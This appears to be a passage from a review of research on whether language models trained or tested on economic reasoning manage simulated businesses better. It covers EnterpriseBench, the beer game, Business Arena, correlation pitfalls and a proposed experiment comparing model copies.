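If one of four answers is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Zhou and colleagues report a gain of 14.7 percent on economic reasoning. If they mean percentage points on the 300 test problems, the model got 44 more right, which is too many to be luck. But the test problems came from the same 15 categories as the training problems, so the result doesn't show whether the training helps with anything else.

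The researchers tested Recon on games it had not trained on. In ten of them, it played against copies of itself 20 times each, and the researchers measured how often the players reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own move. The rate rose by 9.5 percentage points, or 19 of 200 games. That is roughly twice the standard error, so the effect is probably real but could be chance. In a second set of games, Recon played against fixed opponents such as GPT-4o mini.

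Reaching an equilibrium also does not necessarily mean earning more. Suppose two shops each make $100 a day when both charge a high price. If only one cuts its price, it makes $150 and the other makes $20. If both cut, each makes $60. Each shop earns more by cutting its price, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to cut. Shops run by a model trained to play the equilibrium would reach it more often, and both would earn less. Zhou and colleagues cite work suggesting that stronger reasoning can reduce cooperation between models.

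None of these games required the model to order stock or manage cash over several months. Neither did the bandit problems on which Schmied and colleagues trained small models. That training made the models explore more and lose less in the kind of game they had practiced.

After training, the forecasting model in *GARP-EFM* predicted people's choices with 17 to 31 percent less error. It never had to choose anything itself, so the result concerns a different skill and doesn't show broader transfer.

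### EnterpriseBench: questions, inventory and a simulated firm

*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models that answer questions well also manage well. It tests the same models on a large set of business and finance questions and on three interactive tasks. The questions cover finding facts in company reports, calculation, professional knowledge and deciding what to do in a given situation.

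The consulting task imitates a job interview at a consulting firm. A second language model plays the interviewer and presents a business problem. The tested model plays the candidate, who has to make a recommendation after asking for the facts it needs. The interviewer reveals these facts only on request. A language model grades the candidate from 0 to 10.

The second task is the beer game, which business schools have used for decades to teach inventory management. The model runs the retailer in a supply chain of four firms for 25 weeks. Each unit in stock costs 0.5 a week, and each unit that customers are still waiting for costs 1. Weekly demand jumps from 100 to 400 near the start. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more to arrive.

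The delay makes it easy to order too much. Suppose a seller aims to keep 400 units in stock. Each week it orders enough to cover current demand, refill its stock and serve waiting customers, but it doesn't count the units it has already ordered. If it starts with 400 units when demand jumps, and 100 units from old orders arrive each week, the first three weeks go as follows.

| Week | Stock left | Customers waiting | New order |
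| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 400 + 300 = 700 |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 400 + 400 + 200 = 1,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 500 | 400 + 400 + 500 = 1,300 |

The firm now has 3,000 units on the way but needs only 2,100 to serve the waiting customers, meet three more weeks of demand and refill its stock. The other three firms in the game use essentially the same rule that led to this excess, so their orders swing widely, and the model has to deal with the effects. STOCKTAKE's simple ordering rule avoids the excess by counting goods still at sea.

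In the third task, the model plans for a consulting firm over 96 time steps. It decides how many consultants to keep, how much risk to accept, and which projects to take and when. One project needs 70 units of work from two consultants, who each do one unit per step. The default schedule runs from step 1 to step 30, which allows only 60 units, and the firm can't bill work after the deadline. Each unit brings in 16,000, so a model that overlooks the 10-unit shortfall loses 160,000 in revenue. The model submits its plan once and can't revise it while the simulation runs, so the task tests planning rather than week-to-week management.

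Yang and colleagues tested four models. The table shows each model's results when it simply reasoned step by step. The static score is the unweighted average of the eight question scores they report.

| Model | Static score | Consulting | Beer game cost | Simulated firm's earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.69 | 7.12 | 25,400 | 5.82 million |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 7.15 | 53,600 | 7.77 million |
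| GLM-5.2 | 0.75 | 7.20 | 21,200 | 7.65 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.76 | 7.06 | 46,700 | 6.65 million |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest static score but nearly the highest cost in the beer game. Its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, had the lowest static score and less than half GPT-4.1's cost. In the simulated firm, however, DeepSeek-V3 came last, as its static score would suggest.

The DeepSeek comparison needs caution because four of the six other methods that Yang and colleagues tried with DeepSeek-V4-Pro also resulted in a cost of 46,700. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The methods may all have led the model to the same simple rule, or the software may have replaced unusable replies with a default order. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did worse on average than a simple rule in STOCKTAKE, so it may really be bad at ordering stock.

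### Nine ways of using the same model

Yang and colleagues also tested nine methods for having the models work through the tasks. One was plain step-by-step reasoning. In two others, the model criticized and corrected its own answers. Another gave the model a memory of earlier cases, and two had several copies of it debate or cooperate. In the last three, the model collected useful strategies or rewrote its own prompt as it gained experience. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 used all nine methods, and the two newer models used seven.

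No method was best for every model and task. Having copies of the model cooperate gave DeepSeek-V3 its lowest beer game cost, 19,400, but gave GPT-4.1 its highest, 54,700. With GPT-4.1, a method called ACE, which builds up a playbook of strategies, had the third-highest static score of the nine methods but earned only 2.9 million in the simulated firm, compared with 8.16 million for the best method.

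Yang and colleagues conclude that static scores do not reliably predict interactive results. Their published figures also allow a rough estimate of the relationship. Ranking the nine methods by average static score and by interactive result gives these rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Model | Static score and low beer game cost | Static score and firm's earnings |
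| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.03 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

With only nine methods, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the figures are consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one. They also compare different uses of the same model, which makes them weak evidence on whether a better model would manage a business better.

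The static questions also have a weakness. Probably only 33 of them test judgment, the category closest to management, since nearly all the scores in that category are multiples of 1/33. If so, DeepSeek-V3's improvement from 0.576 to 0.727 when it revised its own answers means it got five more questions right.

### Newer models in longer simulations

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, with 15 models run ten times each at their highest reasoning setting. Each agent starts with 80,000 dollars and runs a wholesale shop, based on real Alibaba listings, that buys from suppliers and sells to firms in several countries.

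Average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 51 percent of all runs lost money. The best strategy written by experts reached $436,195, but this probably overstates how well a fixed strategy would do elsewhere, because it was the best of several in the same simulated world. Still, strong reasoning was not enough to make most of these models dependable managers.

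Newer models seem to manage businesses better. Pan and colleagues appear to list the models in order of net worth, and in all five cases with an older and a newer version from the same line, the newer one is higher. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol is above GPT-5.5, and Kimi K3 is above Kimi K2.6.

Answering customers' questions correctly, however, had little to do with the difference between the best and worst earners. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the facts right in 90 percent of its replies and MiniMax M2.5 in 88 percent. MiniMax M2.5 also turned a larger share of inquiries into sales, 73 percent compared with 57. But in one run it charged the same price for a product in every country, although it had recognized that delivery costs differed, and 98 of its 142 orders sold for less than they cost to supply.

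### Why a correlation across models can mislead

No known study gives the same models both a rationality test and a long business simulation and reports the correlation. Individual cases can't replace such a study. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no preference cycles in Buchanan and Foster's test and then managed Andon Market, which lost money, but one store with high fixed costs can't show how models compare.

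Even a high correlation might not mean that economic reasoning helps in business. Developers improve many things at once, including reasoning, tool use and memory for long tasks, so newer models tend to score higher on everything. Two skills can then rise together without either helping the other. The invented results below illustrate this.

| Model | Released | Rationality score | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
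| A | 2024 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 2024 | 60 | 10 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 50 |

Across all four models, the correlation between rationality score and profit is 0.84. But of the two models from each year, the one with the higher score made less money.

A useful correlation would therefore have to come from models released at about the same time. Some of the data already exist. *CEO-Bench* (2026) gave 16 models a million dollars each to run a simulated company for 500 days, and nine of them also appear in Business Arena. Researchers could give STEER questions to these nine models at little cost. But with only nine models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 30 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Several versions from the same developer shouldn't count as fully independent.

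### An experiment on copies of one model

Researchers could get a clearer answer by comparing three copies of an open model that can run a simulated business. One copy would train on economics problems, as Recon did, and another would train for equally long on mathematics problems unrelated to economics. The third would get no extra training. All three would manage the same simulated firm, with the same customers and starting cash.

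If only the economics version earned more than the untrained one, training in economic reasoning would have improved the model's management. If the mathematics version's earnings rose just as much, the benefit would come from reasoning practice in general. If both versions scored higher on STEER but earned no more, better test answers would not have helped the business. The researchers would have to repeat the training several times, because a single run can turn out unusually well or badly.

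They would also need many more simulation runs than AutoVend's three per model. If profits typically vary by 30,000 yuan between runs, roughly as they did in AutoVend, each version would need about 35 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20,000 yuan difference.

Two further measurements would help to interpret the result. The first, used in *CEO Arena* (2026), compares each model with a fixed rule-based manager that takes over the same company in the same market, which shows whether the model does better than a simple policy. The second is a count of failed tool calls, because *CEO Arena* also warns that an agent's results depend partly on how reliably it uses the software. Without this count, a version that had only learned to format its answers more reliably could appear to make better economic decisions.
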